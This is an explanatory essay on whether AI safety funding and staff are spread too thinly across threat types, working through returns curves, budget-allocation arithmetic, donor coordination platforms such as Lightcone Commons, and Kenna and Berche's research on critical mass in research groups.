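# Spreading AI Safety Effort Too Thin: Critical Mass, Diminishing Returns and the Effect of Growing Funds

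## The dilution argument and what it assumes

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing great harm. It could cause such harm in several distinct ways, or threat types. AI systems might pursue goals nobody meant to give them, help a terrorist group make a pathogen, break into the computers that run a power grid, or let a small group of people seize power. An effort is the people and money devoted to any one of these threats.

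The dilution argument is that AI safety is a small field, and if it divides its people and money among all threat types, it will end up with many efforts that are each too weak to succeed. Dilution is the resulting loss in the field's total results. The proposed remedy is concentration, which means putting most of the resources into one or a few threat types.

### The premises

In numbered steps, the argument runs like this:

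1. The field is small.
2. There are many threat types.
3. An effort below a certain size achieves little or nothing.
4. What matters is the total reduction in danger, even if some threats get no attention at all.

From these it follows that an even spread fails everywhere, and that the field should fund a few efforts properly.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims of fact. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, with slightly more than half of them in technical research. One reader replied that dozens of organisations were missing from the count, so the true figure is probably higher. Whether the field is small depends on the comparison. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written in 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo Research, compared it with the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000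 people, and the Apollo programme, which had 400,000. If making AI safe is a job of that order, a field of 1,100 is more than a hundred times too small. Money was also short by that standard, as philanthropic funders were giving high double-digit millions of dollars a year when Hobbhahn wrote.

The number of threat types depends on how one counts them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, drawn from an earlier grouping of 1,725 documented risks. Someone interested only in the gravest dangers might list four or five. One can also keep subdividing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers only security, meaning the protection of AI systems from theft and attack and the defence of everyone else against AI-assisted hacking. It still has enough candidate projects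 to fill one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranks first for importance, and a shared library of security guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness.

Premise 3 is about the returns curve, the relation between the resources put into an effort and the results it produces. It needs the numbers to fall in a particular range. Take the 1,100 people and suppose, purely as an illustration, that an effort needs 100 people before it achieves anything. An even split over 24 threat types puts about 46 people on each, and all 24 efforts fail. An even split over four threat types puts 275 people on each, and all four work. Now raise the invented minimum to 2,000. No division helps any more, including the one that puts everybody on a single threat. So the minimum has to be larger than an even share of the field and no larger than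 the whole of it. (Dividing 1,100 by 24 is crude in any case. The headcount covers organisations concerned with very advanced AI, while the list of 24 also includes discrimination and environmental harm.)

An exactly even split is a simplification. The usual advice in risk management is closer to proportionality. As Saeri and colleagues describe it, the ISO 31000 standard has organisations allocate effort to each risk in proportion to its expected harm. Their experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic steps against them. The proportional rule would therefore give all 24 a share of the effort, but if premise 3 is true, some of those shares may be too small to be worth having.

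Premise 4 is about values, and it is easy to miss because it is only implied by the "should" in the conclusion. Someone could accept the facts and the minimum size and still object to leaving the people exposed to a neglected threat with no protection. Choosing the few threats to fund also requires value judgements. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. A funder who wants to pick the worst threat has to decide how these harms compare.

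The worry about spreading effort too thin is older than AI safety. In *Smart Specialisation*, a brief for the European commissioner for research, Foray, David and Hall (2009) wrote that a region that leads in no major technology might divide its research money among biotechnology, information technology and nanotechnology, "not making much of an impact in any one area". They preferred specialisation, but wanted local entrepreneurs to discover by trying what the region could do well, rather than have officials choose the specialities from a grand plan. Policymakers took up the idea quickly, but by 2011 Foray and colleagues were complaining that the theory behind it was still modest and the evidence inadequate.

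Whatever the quality of the evidence, the comparison with AI safety is weaker than it looks. A region that skips nanotechnology can buy it from one that didn't, but if the whole AI safety field skips a threat, nobody will be developing protection against it unless governments or companies outside the field do.

### Returns curves

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and judging that premise takes a few ideas from economics. The most basic is the returns curve, which plots output against input, such as square metres of garden cleared against hours spent weeding.

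Diminishing returns mean that each added unit of resources yields less than the one before. An apple picker fills the first basket quickly from the low branches but needs a ladder to fill the last. A graph of total yield against resources flattens in this case, and the curve is called concave. With increasing returns, each added unit yields more than the one before, so the curve steepens and is called convex. A jigsaw puzzle has increasing returns for most of the time it takes, because each piece placed leaves fewer to search through and more edges to match.

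A threshold is a size below which an effort achieves nothing or almost nothing. For example, two people cannot get a piano up a flight of stairs without two more to help. In many activities, returns change more gradually and follow an S-shaped curve, increasing at first and diminishing later. A person learning to touch-type is slow for weeks, then improves quickly, and after a year gains very little from another month of practice.

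The remaining distinction is between marginal and average results. If a lemonade stall sells ten cups in its first hour, six in its second and two in its third, the average is six cups an hour. The marginal result of the third hour, which is what that hour added, is two. A donor with a little money for an effort that already exists should care about the marginal result. But the marginal result can badly mislead someone deciding whether an effort should exist at all. If a piano takes four people to move, the second and third people add nothing, yet the four together move it, and the average result per person is respectable.

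If returns diminish from the very first dollar, premise 3 is false and a small effort is the most productive kind there is, per dollar. If there is a threshold, or an S-shaped curve with a long flat start, the premise is true for efforts still on the flat part and irrelevant to those beyond it. The same field can therefore be too thinly spread in one year and too concentrated ten years later, with no change in the curve. (How to find the best division for a given curve is a problem with an exact mathematical answer.)

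### Spreading over threats, approaches and organisations

Complaints that AI safety is "spread too thin" can refer to different things. The field might be spread over threat types, such as engineered pathogens and misaligned systems, over research approaches to a single threat, or over organisations, many of which could be working on the same threat in the same way. The argument above is about threat types and does not automatically apply to research approaches or organisations.

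Researchers worried about misaligned systems may take different approaches, such as trying to read a model's internal workings, building tests that expose bad behaviour, or finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. If any one of these worked well enough, the failure of the rest would matter much less. Suppose, for illustration, that five small teams each pursue a different approach, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Putting all five teams on one approach is better only if it raises that approach's chance from 10% to more than 41%. That depends on whether the researchers can build on each other's work, and people with strongly different ideas about a problem may hardly speed each other up when they share an office.

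A threshold would still matter here, because a team too small to finish anything does not have a 10% chance of success. But spreading effort over several approaches is attractive because one success can be enough, and this does not hold for types of threat, since a complete defence against engineered pathogens does nothing to stop a coup.

Hobbhahn's essay makes the fullest case for more organisations, though it warns of bias, since Hobbhahn had just founded one. Hobbhahn accepted that it is normally smarter to join an existing organisation, which already has mentors and a structure, but argued that existing organisations were not growing fast enough to hire the good people who applied. Hobbhahn guessed, from hiring rounds and conversations and without a solid method, that there were between two and twenty times as many capable candidates as places. If those people would otherwise do no safety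 work, a new organisation takes little from the existing ones, and little is lost even if it fails. The essay also argues that nobody can tell in advance who will do the important work, so "spreading bets wider is better", and the best people can still gather in one place once there is evidence of who they are.

Hobbhahn's proposal for starter packages also hints at a minimum size. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, and suggested that two to five people could begin with a six-month trial. A year's funding for a group of five would total $0.5 million to $1.5 million. This is a founder's judgement of what a new research group needs to get started, not of the minimum for an effort against a whole threat type. Five people may well produce a useful paper on how AI could help an attacker make a pathogen, but getting governments to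 act on it is a different kind of work.

It is surprisingly hard to find out how the field divides its effort among threats. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Michael Dickens's review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covered 34 areas of interest and identified 77 organisations. These figures don't show how thinly effort is spread across threats, because an area of interest is not a threat type and a count of organisations leaves out their size. *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone had matched organisations to the kinds of failure they work against, and received no answer. So people who say the field has diluted itself across threats are probably relying on impressions.

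### The case for spreading

Opponents of concentration start from diminishing returns. The first people to work on a neglected threat can do the easiest useful work, while the five-hundredth person on a popular one adds much less. Neglect also guides at least one large philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, whose *Project Tailwind* (September 2026) is a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Concentration also risks favouring the wrong threat. When Saeri and colleagues let each expert name three top concerns out of 24, 26.8% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks, only about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an earlier set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, found that many saw takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but also that more of them disputed such standard views than the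 interviewer had expected. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* warns that a fixation on future systems able to do almost everything can lead people to ignore dangers that will arrive sooner. None of this refutes premise 3, because a threat can be neglected and important but still too difficult for a handful of people to tackle.

### Bread and butter

A similar complaint has a different remedy. In *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, Miles Brundage borrows a line from *The Lord of the Rings* about butter spread over too much bread. The butter is the talent and time that go into making AI safe and secure, and the bread is AI development and deployment, including all the companies, models and products that need safety work. By any measure, there is very little safety effort for the amount of AI being developed and deployed. Policymakers will soon have the same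 problem, since they will have to assess the risks of many companies and models. Brundage thinks the problem is not improving, even though people and money are flowing into safety, because AI development and deployment are growing faster.

Staffing at the large companies gives this some support. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covered five of them and put the safety team at under 5% of staff at each, and under 1% at one.

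Brundage's claim is about the total amount of safety effort, while the dilution argument is about how to divide a given total among threats. A field that put everyone on misaligned systems would have no dilution across threat types, but its effort would be spread just as thinly across AI projects. Brundage therefore asks whether companies and governments should slow development or merge projects, perhaps into an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, so that each project gets more safety work. Brundage acknowledges that merging could weaken competition or hand the lead to authoritarian countries, that there may be legal and political barriers, and that a merged project might advance so quickly that the gain disappears. Brundage also suggests milder versions, such as consolidating only the security of data centres or requiring companies to share safety lessons,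 and wonders how much AI could add to the total by automating security engineering.

The two claims overlap at premise 1. If the job grows faster than the field, a field that has nearly tripled its headcount in three years can still be small relative to the job, and an effort that was large enough in 2022 may now be below its minimum size.

### Questions the argument turns on

- Is there a minimum useful size for an effort against a threat type, and is it nearer five people or five hundred?
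- Past that size, how quickly do returns diminish? If they fall off fast, a field that concentrates soon wastes its extra people.
- How sure can anyone be about which threats will matter, and about where the minimum lies?
- How much of the work protects against several threats at once? An even split on paper dilutes much less if the efforts can share most of what they produce.
- Does the world need to meet every threat, or is a large reduction in one worth having when the others remain?
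- Is the field still small enough, relative to the number of threats, for an even share to fall short?

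## How dividing a budget changes the total result

In this example, a funder divides a fixed budget among six threats that are equally grave and equally hard to reduce. The efforts to reduce them therefore share one returns curve, f(x), where x is the money an effort receives, in millions of dollars, and f(x) is what it achieves. The funder wants the largest total over all six, and the best division depends only on the size of the budget and the shape of the curve. The curves and sums of money are illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic. Adding up the six results assumes that halving one threat is worth the same whatever happens to the other five, which is wrong for threats that compound.

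### Diminishing returns

Suppose returns diminish, and one effort has $6m while another has $4m. The smaller effort would do more with its next dollar than the larger one did with its last, so the funder gains by moving a dollar across. That holds for any two unequal efforts, and the funder runs out of such improvements only when all six have the same amount. An even split is therefore best. (The general form of this is Jensen's inequality: on a concave curve, the average of the results is never higher than the result of the average.)

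One curve of this sort is f(x) = ln(1 + x/10), where ln is the natural logarithm and x is an effort's funding in millions of dollars. With $30m, six efforts at $5m each total 2.43, three at $10m each total 2.08, and one at $30m gets 1.39. Splitting the money evenly across six efforts gives the highest total at every other budget too, but the choice hardly matters when the budget is very small. With $600,000, the six-way split yields 0.060 and the single effort 0.058, because the curve is almost straight near zero.

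If some threats are more severe than others, the funder should divide the budget so that severity times marginal return is the same for every threat. The marginal return on this curve is 1/(10 + x). If one of two threats is twice as severe as the other, the best division of $30m is $23.3m for the more severe threat and $6.7m for the other. As the budget grows far beyond $10m, the division approaches two to one. The proportional rule of ISO 31000 gives the same ratio, so the usual risk management advice is about right if returns are roughly logarithmic and the budget is large.

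### Increasing returns

With increasing returns, the funder gets the largest total by giving the whole budget to one effort. A larger effort achieves more with its next dollar than a smaller one did with its last, so moving money from the smaller to the larger raises the total. For example, if f(x) = x²/100, with x in millions of dollars, six efforts at $5m each produce a total of 1.5, while one effort at $30m produces 9.

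The returns on any real effort must eventually stop increasing, because the effort cannot remove more than the whole threat. But returns could well increase over the first few million dollars, for instance because a new group has to hire and train people before it produces anything.

### S-shaped curves

One S-shaped curve is f(x) = x²/(x² + 100), where x is an effort's funding in millions of dollars and f(x) is the fraction of the threat it removes. For small sums, f(x) is close to x²/100, so doubling the money roughly quadruples the result. The curve is steepest at about $5.8m and then flattens. An effort with $10m removes half the threat, and one with $30m removes 90%.

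The most efficient size is the one with the highest average result per dollar. The average is f(x)/x, or x/(x² + 100), which peaks at x = 10, where each million removes 0.05 of the threat on average. The marginal return at that size is also 0.05. The two are equal at the peak because the average rises as long as the next dollar adds more than the average, and falls once it adds less.

A $30m budget divided equally among one to six efforts gives these totals:

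| Efforts | Money for each | Result of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30m | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | $15m | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 3 | $10m | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | $7.5m | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 5 | $6m | 0.26 | 1.32 |
| 6 | $5m | 0.20 | 1.20 |

No division of the $30m, equal or unequal, removes more than three efforts at $10m each. A million dollars removes at most 0.05 on average, so $30m can remove at most 1.5, and this division removes exactly that.

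For any budget B, in millions, n equal efforts produce a total result of nB²/(B² + 100n²). Adding one more effort raises that total once B passes 10√(n(n + 1)). The second effort is worth adding above $14.1m, the third above $24.5m, the fourth above $34.6m, the fifth above $44.7m and the sixth above $54.8m. So the funder can divide the budget by $10m, the most efficient size for an effort, and round to roughly the nearest whole number. Above about $55m, all six threats should get money. Past $60m, every effort is beyond its most efficient size, and the problem is again one of diminishing returns.

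Suppose there is a hard threshold, so that an effort achieves nothing with less than $10m and gains nothing from funding beyond that. A funder can then afford three efforts with $30m, and still only three with $39m.

### How rarely a single bet is best

The dilution argument is sound in this example, because a funder who spreads $30m over all six threats loses a fifth of what the money could have achieved. But a funder who responds to the argument by putting all the money into one threat loses two fifths, twice as much as by funding all six.

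A single effort is the best plan only for budgets below $14.1m, about 1.4 times the most efficient size. Between $14.1m and $24.5m, two efforts do better. A single effort still beats the six-way split in that range, which may be why it looks attractive to people who compare only those two plans.

Dividing the budget can still score higher when one threat is graver than the others. Suppose one is three times as grave as each of the rest, so that its results count three times. Putting the whole $30m on it scores 2.7, while giving it $20m and another threat $10m scores 2.9. The single bet becomes best only when the gravest threat is more than about five and a half times as grave as each of the rest. Someone could believe that about takeover by misaligned AI, but their case for a single bet would then rest mostly on how grave they think that threat is, and very little on the point about dilution.

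Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described the choice between compromise and concentration more generally in the essay *Convex and Concave Dispositions* (2020). When something is divided between two options, the total value can be plotted against the share that goes to one of them. If the line bulges upwards, a compromise is best, and if it sags, either extreme is better than the middle. Buterin argued that people tend to expect one of these shapes in general, and that this affects their view of many different questions. On the S-shaped curve, each expectation is right at some budgets. With two threats and $10m, an even split achieves 0.4 and a single effort 0.5, but with $20m, the even split achieves 1.0 and the single effort 0.8. People who disagree about spreading effort may therefore agree about how research works but disagree about how much money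 there is.

### Why the best marginal return can mislead

A common rule for donors is to give each dollar wherever its marginal return is highest. Computer scientists call this a greedy rule, because it takes the best next step without looking further ahead. It finds the best split, which is an even one, when returns diminish, but it fails on the S-shaped curve, even for a donor who knows the curve exactly.

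When none of the six efforts has any money, the marginal return, 200x/(x² + 100)², is zero for all of them, so the donor has to choose one arbitrarily. Once that effort has any money, its marginal return stays above zero however much more it gets, while the other five remain at zero. The rule therefore puts all $30m into one effort and achieves 0.9 instead of 1.5. A donor who gives in steps of $1m does slightly better, achieving a total of 1.06. The first effort gets $25m, after which the next $1m would achieve more in a second effort, which gets the remaining $5m.

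If a donor starts from an even split, with $5m in each effort, comparing marginal returns gives no reason to prefer any of them, because the return is 0.064 per million everywhere. An extra million would bring only 0.05 under the best division, so a donor who judged a field by its marginal return would prefer the even split. Moving $1m from one effort to another raises the total by only 0.003, which is easy to dismiss as noise, but closing an effort and giving its $5m to another raises it by 0.1. Doing that three times raises the total from 1.2 to 1.5.

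The rule can also lead a donor to spend nothing on the six threats. A seventh option, with diminishing returns, might be a small grants programme that achieves 0.2 × ln(1 + x/10). Its first million yields 0.019, about twice as much as a first million spent on any of the threats. A donor who allocates $10m one million at a time gives all of it to the grants programme, because each new million there still looks better than a first million elsewhere. This achieves a total of 0.14, whereas spending the same $10m on a single threat would have achieved 0.5.

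Neglect is also a poor guide to where to spend, because on an S-shaped curve a threat can have so little funding that the next dollar has no effect.

A better procedure is to compare whole plans. The funder estimates what each effort would achieve at its most efficient size, divides that by the cost, and funds the best value first until the money runs out. An effort on the borderline then gets either nothing or about $10m, and a small change in the estimate can decide which. Research into how well such an effort would work is therefore worth much more than it would be under diminishing returns, where a small error in the estimate changes the grant only slightly.

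If efforts have thresholds of different sizes, choosing among them is a knapsack problem, named after the puzzle of packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. No known method solves every large case quickly, but this isn't much of an obstacle for AI safety. Even the 24 risks listed in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues allow only 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible selections, and a laptop can try them all. The main obstacle is that the calculation requires curves relating each effort's funding to its results, and nobody knows these curves.

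### Many donors deciding separately

The arithmetic so far assumes a single funder, but AI safety has many. With diminishing returns, this makes little difference if donors can see what others have given. Each gives to the effort with the best marginal return, so they reach the even split without discussing it.

A minimum size changes that. Suppose ten donors have $1m each and face ten equally good projects, each of which needs $10m to achieve anything. Together, the donors have exactly enough for one project. If they choose independently and at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is one in a billion, and otherwise they achieve nothing. If each donor has funded a different project, no donor can fix this alone, because moving $1m only raises another project from $1m to $2m. On the gentler S-shaped curve, ten efforts with $1m each would achieve a total of 0.10, while one with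 $10m would achieve 0.5.

Donors who agree on a project still have to settle who pays for it. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform, explains on its website that investors in a promising company want to be first, since early money buys the most equity, whereas donors to a promising charity want to be last, because if others cover it, they can spend their own money on things that only they care about. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier grants programme, called this "donor-chicken", in which donors hold back to see whether somebody else will pay. Meanwhile the project faces weeks or months of uncertainty, and it becomes harder to try out something small.

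Donors do sometimes fund the same organisation without any formal arrangement. Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, started in May 2023 with eight people. According to *Regranting in 2026*, an account of a programme run by the funding platform Manifund, Apollo had $2m from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before three individuals added $335,000 later that year. At Hobbhahn's figure of $100,000 to $300,000 per person, eight people cost between $0.8m and $2.4m a year, so the large grants had probably already brought Apollo past its minimum size. The later donors therefore ran much less risk of wasting their money on something too small to work. *Regranting in 2026* rates their contribution as less exciting than some others because the $2m had come first.

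When no large donor goes first, there are other ways to get ten people to the same project:

- **Conditional pledges.** Each donor promises $1m to a project on condition that it reaches $10m by some date, and keeps the money if it doesn't. Crowdfunding sites work like this. The pledge removes the risk of paying for a tenth of a project, but if the ten donors pledge to ten different projects, all the pledges lapse. It works better if each donor pledges to several projects at once and pays only for whichever reaches its target first.
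- **Focal points.** The economist Thomas Schelling used this term for an option that stands out enough for people who can't talk to expect each other to choose it. Two friends who have lost each other in Paris might both try the Eiffel Tower. For donors, the top entry in a public ranking could serve. When Saeri and colleagues reported that weapons and cyberattacks were their experts' most common top concern, they created a possible focal point, whether or not they meant to. The drawback is that the most conspicuous project needn't be the best one.
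- **Donor lotteries.** The ten put their money into a pot and draw lots, and the winner decides where the whole $10m goes. Each swaps a certain $1m, which is useless alone, for a one-in-ten chance of directing a useful sum. The winner also has good reason to spend time studying the options, which would hardly be worth it for $1m.

A joint platform is meant to do more than any of these by showing donors each other's plans and dividing the cost among them before anyone pays.

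### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs the online forum LessWrong, opened such a platform in 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the launch post by the organisation's head, Oliver Habryka, describes how it works. Each funder enters a funding order, which states what their money should go to first, up to what amount, what comes next, and so on until the budget is gone. Evaluators, whom the platform pays to investigate applications, also enter funding orders. A funder can rank projects directly or rank evaluators and defer to their choices.

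When funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. In Habryka's example, one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder covers the remaining $50,000 alone. As an illustration, if the first funder's budget were $2m and the second's $1m, the first would pay about $66,700 and the second about $83,300.

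Funders don't commit money in advance. They can read all the applications, simulate where their money would go, and leave if they don't like the result. If one of them changes a budget or an order near the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved their final allocation. They then have two months to pay, and anyone who fails to do so can never take part again. This is close to a conditional pledge, except that each funder's promise depends on the whole pattern of grants rather than on one project reaching a target.

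The platform would show each of the ten donors, while they could still change their minds, that their project was going to get $1m of the $10m it needed. This is better than finding out afterwards, but the platform would not choose the project for them. The funding order also follows the marginal rule, since in Habryka's description a funder supports the best project until another dollar there is only as good as a dollar for the next one. A project that achieves nothing below $10m fits badly into such an order. An evaluator would have to treat the whole $10m as a single item and persuade enough funders to do the same.

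The rule for splitting bills doesn't fully prevent donor-chicken, either. Suppose two funders with equal budgets both want a project that costs $100,000, so each owes $50,000. If one quietly removes the project from their order, the other pays for all of it, and the first has $50,000 to spend on something else. The other funders may notice and object, and funders who expect to meet again every three months have some reason not to do this. Lightcone Commons calls the rule "not a perfect algorithm" but good enough.

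For work that cannot wait three months, a funder can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them grants a project $10,000 and a group later agrees to fund it in a normal round, the first $10,000 of that funding refills the budget. This lets one person get a project started without waiting for the group to assemble.

Habryka expected Lightcone Commons' first round to distribute $15m to $25m. The launch summary put it at about $20m and invited donors who give at least $100,000 a year. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz were among the largest funders, and two existing funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, planned to contribute about $2m each. Applications closed in August 2026, recommendations were due in October, and Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and reported on them. The $20m was a forecast, and proving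 that donors had coordinated better would require comparing the grants with what the same people would have funded separately, even if the total were larger.

The size of the round was not new. The platform builds on the S-process, software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had used for years to combine the judgements of several recommenders and funders. In 2023 that fund announced a round of $21.29m, slightly above the top of its estimate. Lightspeed Grants recommended $9.62m of that. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the main changes are four rounds a year and less work for applicants and evaluators. Other funds are starting to share the same applications. A proposal to the Epistemics Fund, which the research organisation Ought sponsors, also enters the standard Lightcone Commons round automatically.

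A joint fund can still spread its money thinly. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders, received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and chose 12 projects for a total of $5.44m, as Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports. Although it turned down about 97% of applicants, the average grant was only about $450,000. That may be plenty for a study by an established institute, but it would be less than Hobbhahn's minimum for a new group of five for a year.

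### What a dominant funder costs

If a single foundation supplied nearly all the money, most of these problems would disappear. It could put $10m into one project without consulting or waiting for other funders. That is a substantial advantage when the curve has a threshold or a long flat start.

The main loss from relying on a single funder is independent judgement. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. With one funder, 20% of good projects go unfunded. With five funders who judge independently, each able to pay for the project alone, only 0.03% are rejected by all five. Rejected applicants can also apply elsewhere, so they have less reason to shape every proposal around one foundation's opinions. Grantees often know the most about a foundation's mistakes, but they may be reluctant to criticise it if no other organisation can pay them.

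However, having several independent funders makes the opposite mistake, funding a harmful project, more likely. If each of five funders has a 5% chance of approving such a project, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. Lightcone Commons has no vetoes, so a project that nearly everybody dislikes can get money from the one funder who wants it. Habryka sees this as a merit, since people with very different views can use the same platform and share the cost of projects they agree on. A high minimum project size gives some protection, because a harmful project that needs $10m can't start with the support of one small donor.

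A dominant funder can try to restore some of the lost variety by delegating. Habryka writes that Tallinn has recruited people with quite different perspectives and given them great freedom, which has led to grants for longevity research and for giving legal rights to rivers, although most of the money goes to work on superintelligent AI. But the money still comes from one person, who can withdraw it. A platform with many donors can also end up with few distinct opinions if most of the donors defer to the same two or three evaluators.

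AI safety has already had many people making grants with money from a single source. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave a large number of individuals budgets to grant as they saw fit, and the grants stopped when FTX collapsed that November. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspects that the field is entering a similarly freewheeling period and asks how Lightcone Commons could make it go better. Young focuses on the grantmakers' mistakes rather than the fraud at FTX, but the sudden loss of money also harmed the projects that relied on it.

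Several donors are safer than one only if they don't all lose their money together. Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (September 2026) that the next large wave of safety funding depended on AI companies' stock-market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and employees at the leading companies obviously are. If so, a fall in AI valuations could hit most of the field's donors at once. One person Chen consulted wondered whether this would matter so much, since safety funding might be worth far less if AI had stalled.

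## Why a research effort may need a minimum size

The S-shaped curve in the worked example was an assumption. Real research follows such a curve only if something makes a small effort less productive per person than a larger one. The usual explanations are fixed costs, projects that cannot be done in part, specialisation, and help from colleagues. These imply very different minimum sizes.

### Fixed costs and indivisible projects

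A fixed cost stays the same however much work an effort does. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) gives buildings, large equipment, and finance and legal staff as examples. Owning a scanner costs a hospital about the same whether it is used for an hour a day or constantly, so each scan costs more when the scanner is used less.

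For an AI safety organisation, the fixed costs are mainly management and security. AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outside researchers who can't protect them from theft, and much of the cost of protection is the same for ten researchers as for fifty. Suppose security and management cost $3m a year and each researcher costs $300,000. An organisation with $3m can't afford any researchers. With $6m it can employ ten, at $600,000 each including overheads, and with $30m it can employ 90, at about $333,000 each. Fixed costs therefore imply a hard threshold, but they also imply that size soon stops mattering. In this example, growing beyond $30m can cut the cost per researcher by at most another tenth.

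Researchers can rent compute, the processing power that AI research runs on, by the hour, so it is less of a fixed cost than it looks. An effort needs to be large because of compute only when the smallest useful experiment is expensive.

Some research projects are indivisible, meaning they yield nothing until they are complete. For these, the minimum size of a research effort is the cost of the cheapest project worth finishing, which can vary enormously even within one threat type. One person can cheaply test whether a chatbot answers questions about growing a virus. Finding out whether the answers help novices in a laboratory takes a trial with many people and a lot of laboratory time. A small team can still be useful if it picks projects it can finish, so indivisibility supports the argument against spreading effort thinly only for threats that offer no worthwhile small projects.

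### Specialisation and colleagues

An effort against AI-assisted pathogens might need a virologist, a machine-learning engineer, a lawyer and somebody who knows how governments buy vaccines. One person doing all four jobs would do most of them badly. The need for specialists therefore suggests a minimum size of roughly one person per speciality, though an effort can be smaller if it hires people part-time or gets help from other organisations.

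Shaun Hendy, deputy director of a New Zealand institute for materials research, argued in the NZ Herald that growing specialisation forces scientists and engineers into ever larger teams. In his studies of patents, Hendy found that networks of tens of thousands of inventors were more productive than networks of thousands. Networks that large presumably span many employers, so specialisation may require a large field but not large organisations.

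Colleagues also catch each other's mistakes and build on each other's ideas. The opportunities for this grow faster than the headcount, since five people form 10 pairs and ten people form 45. But each person can keep up with only a limited number of colleagues, so the benefit should level off at some size. The physicists Ralph Kenna and Bertrand Berche built a model of this idea and used it to estimate that size.

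### Kenna and Berche's model

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *The extensive nature of group quality*, write the strength of a research group as

S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

where N is the number of people, a is the average strength each would have alone, and b is the average extra strength from each pair who work together. Dividing by N gives the group's quality per head, which rises in a straight line as the group grows.

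Above a certain size, which Kenna and Berche call the upper critical mass, a researcher can no longer work closely with everyone in the group, and it breaks into subgroups. Beyond that size, a larger group gains only from the links between subgroups, and quality per head rises much more slowly. The model also predicts that this slower rise will be slower still in subjects where the upper critical mass is larger.

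Kenna and Berche tested the model on Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the research that each university submitted in each subject. The grades ran from unclassified up to four stars. They converted the grades into a score using England's funding formula, which gave four-star work seven times as much money as two-star work, three-star work three times as much as two-star work, and nothing to work below two stars. A group whose work all earned four stars would score 100. A "group" here is everybody a university entered in a subject, which can include several separate laboratories.

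In applied mathematics there were 45 groups, ranging from one person to 80. Quality per head rose steeply with size up to 12.5 people, give or take 1.8, and slowly after that. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, repeated the exercise for many other subjects, and Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Statistics of statisticians*, added statistics. These are some of their estimates, rounded to whole people:

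| Subject | Groups assessed | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6 | 13 |
| Statistics and operational research | 30 | 9 | 17 |
| Biology | 51 | 10 | 21 |
| Physics | 42 | 13 | 25 |
| Politics and international studies | 59 | 13 | 25 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20 | 41 |
| Computer science | 81 | 6, 16 or 25 | 11, 33 or 49 |

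The algebra below shows why the lower critical mass is always half the upper one. In pure mathematics the line had no bend. The smallest group entered had four people, so Kenna and Berche infer that any bend must come at four or below. In *Do too many researchers spoil the outcome?* (Jump, 2012), Kenna said that physics differs from pure mathematics because its experiments often need many people working together.

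In computer science, three possible bends fit the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche take this as a sign that the field is several subjects with different ways of working. Computer science is also the subject closest to technical AI safety, so the estimate that would be most useful here is one of the least certain.

The French data are weaker because France's assessment agency had covered only 41 institutions, ten of them traditional universities, and gave each collection of teams a single mark. When Kenna and Berche put the British results into similarly broad categories, the two countries' patterns overlapped well. The overlap supports the finding that larger groups score higher, but the French marks are too coarse to show a bend.

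### What splitting a group costs

Below the bend, quality per head is a₁ + b₁N, so total strength is a₁N + b₁N². The second term soon dominates, so strength grows roughly with the square of the headcount. In applied mathematics, Kenna and Berche's fitted line is about 5 + 2.5N, which gives a group of six a quality of 20 and a total strength of 120. Doubling the group to twelve raises quality to 35 and total strength to 420, three and a half times as much.

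Splitting the group of twelve into two groups of six reduces the total from 420 to 240, a loss of 43%. In general, splitting a group of N in half reduces the total by b₁N²/2, because it breaks all the links between the halves.

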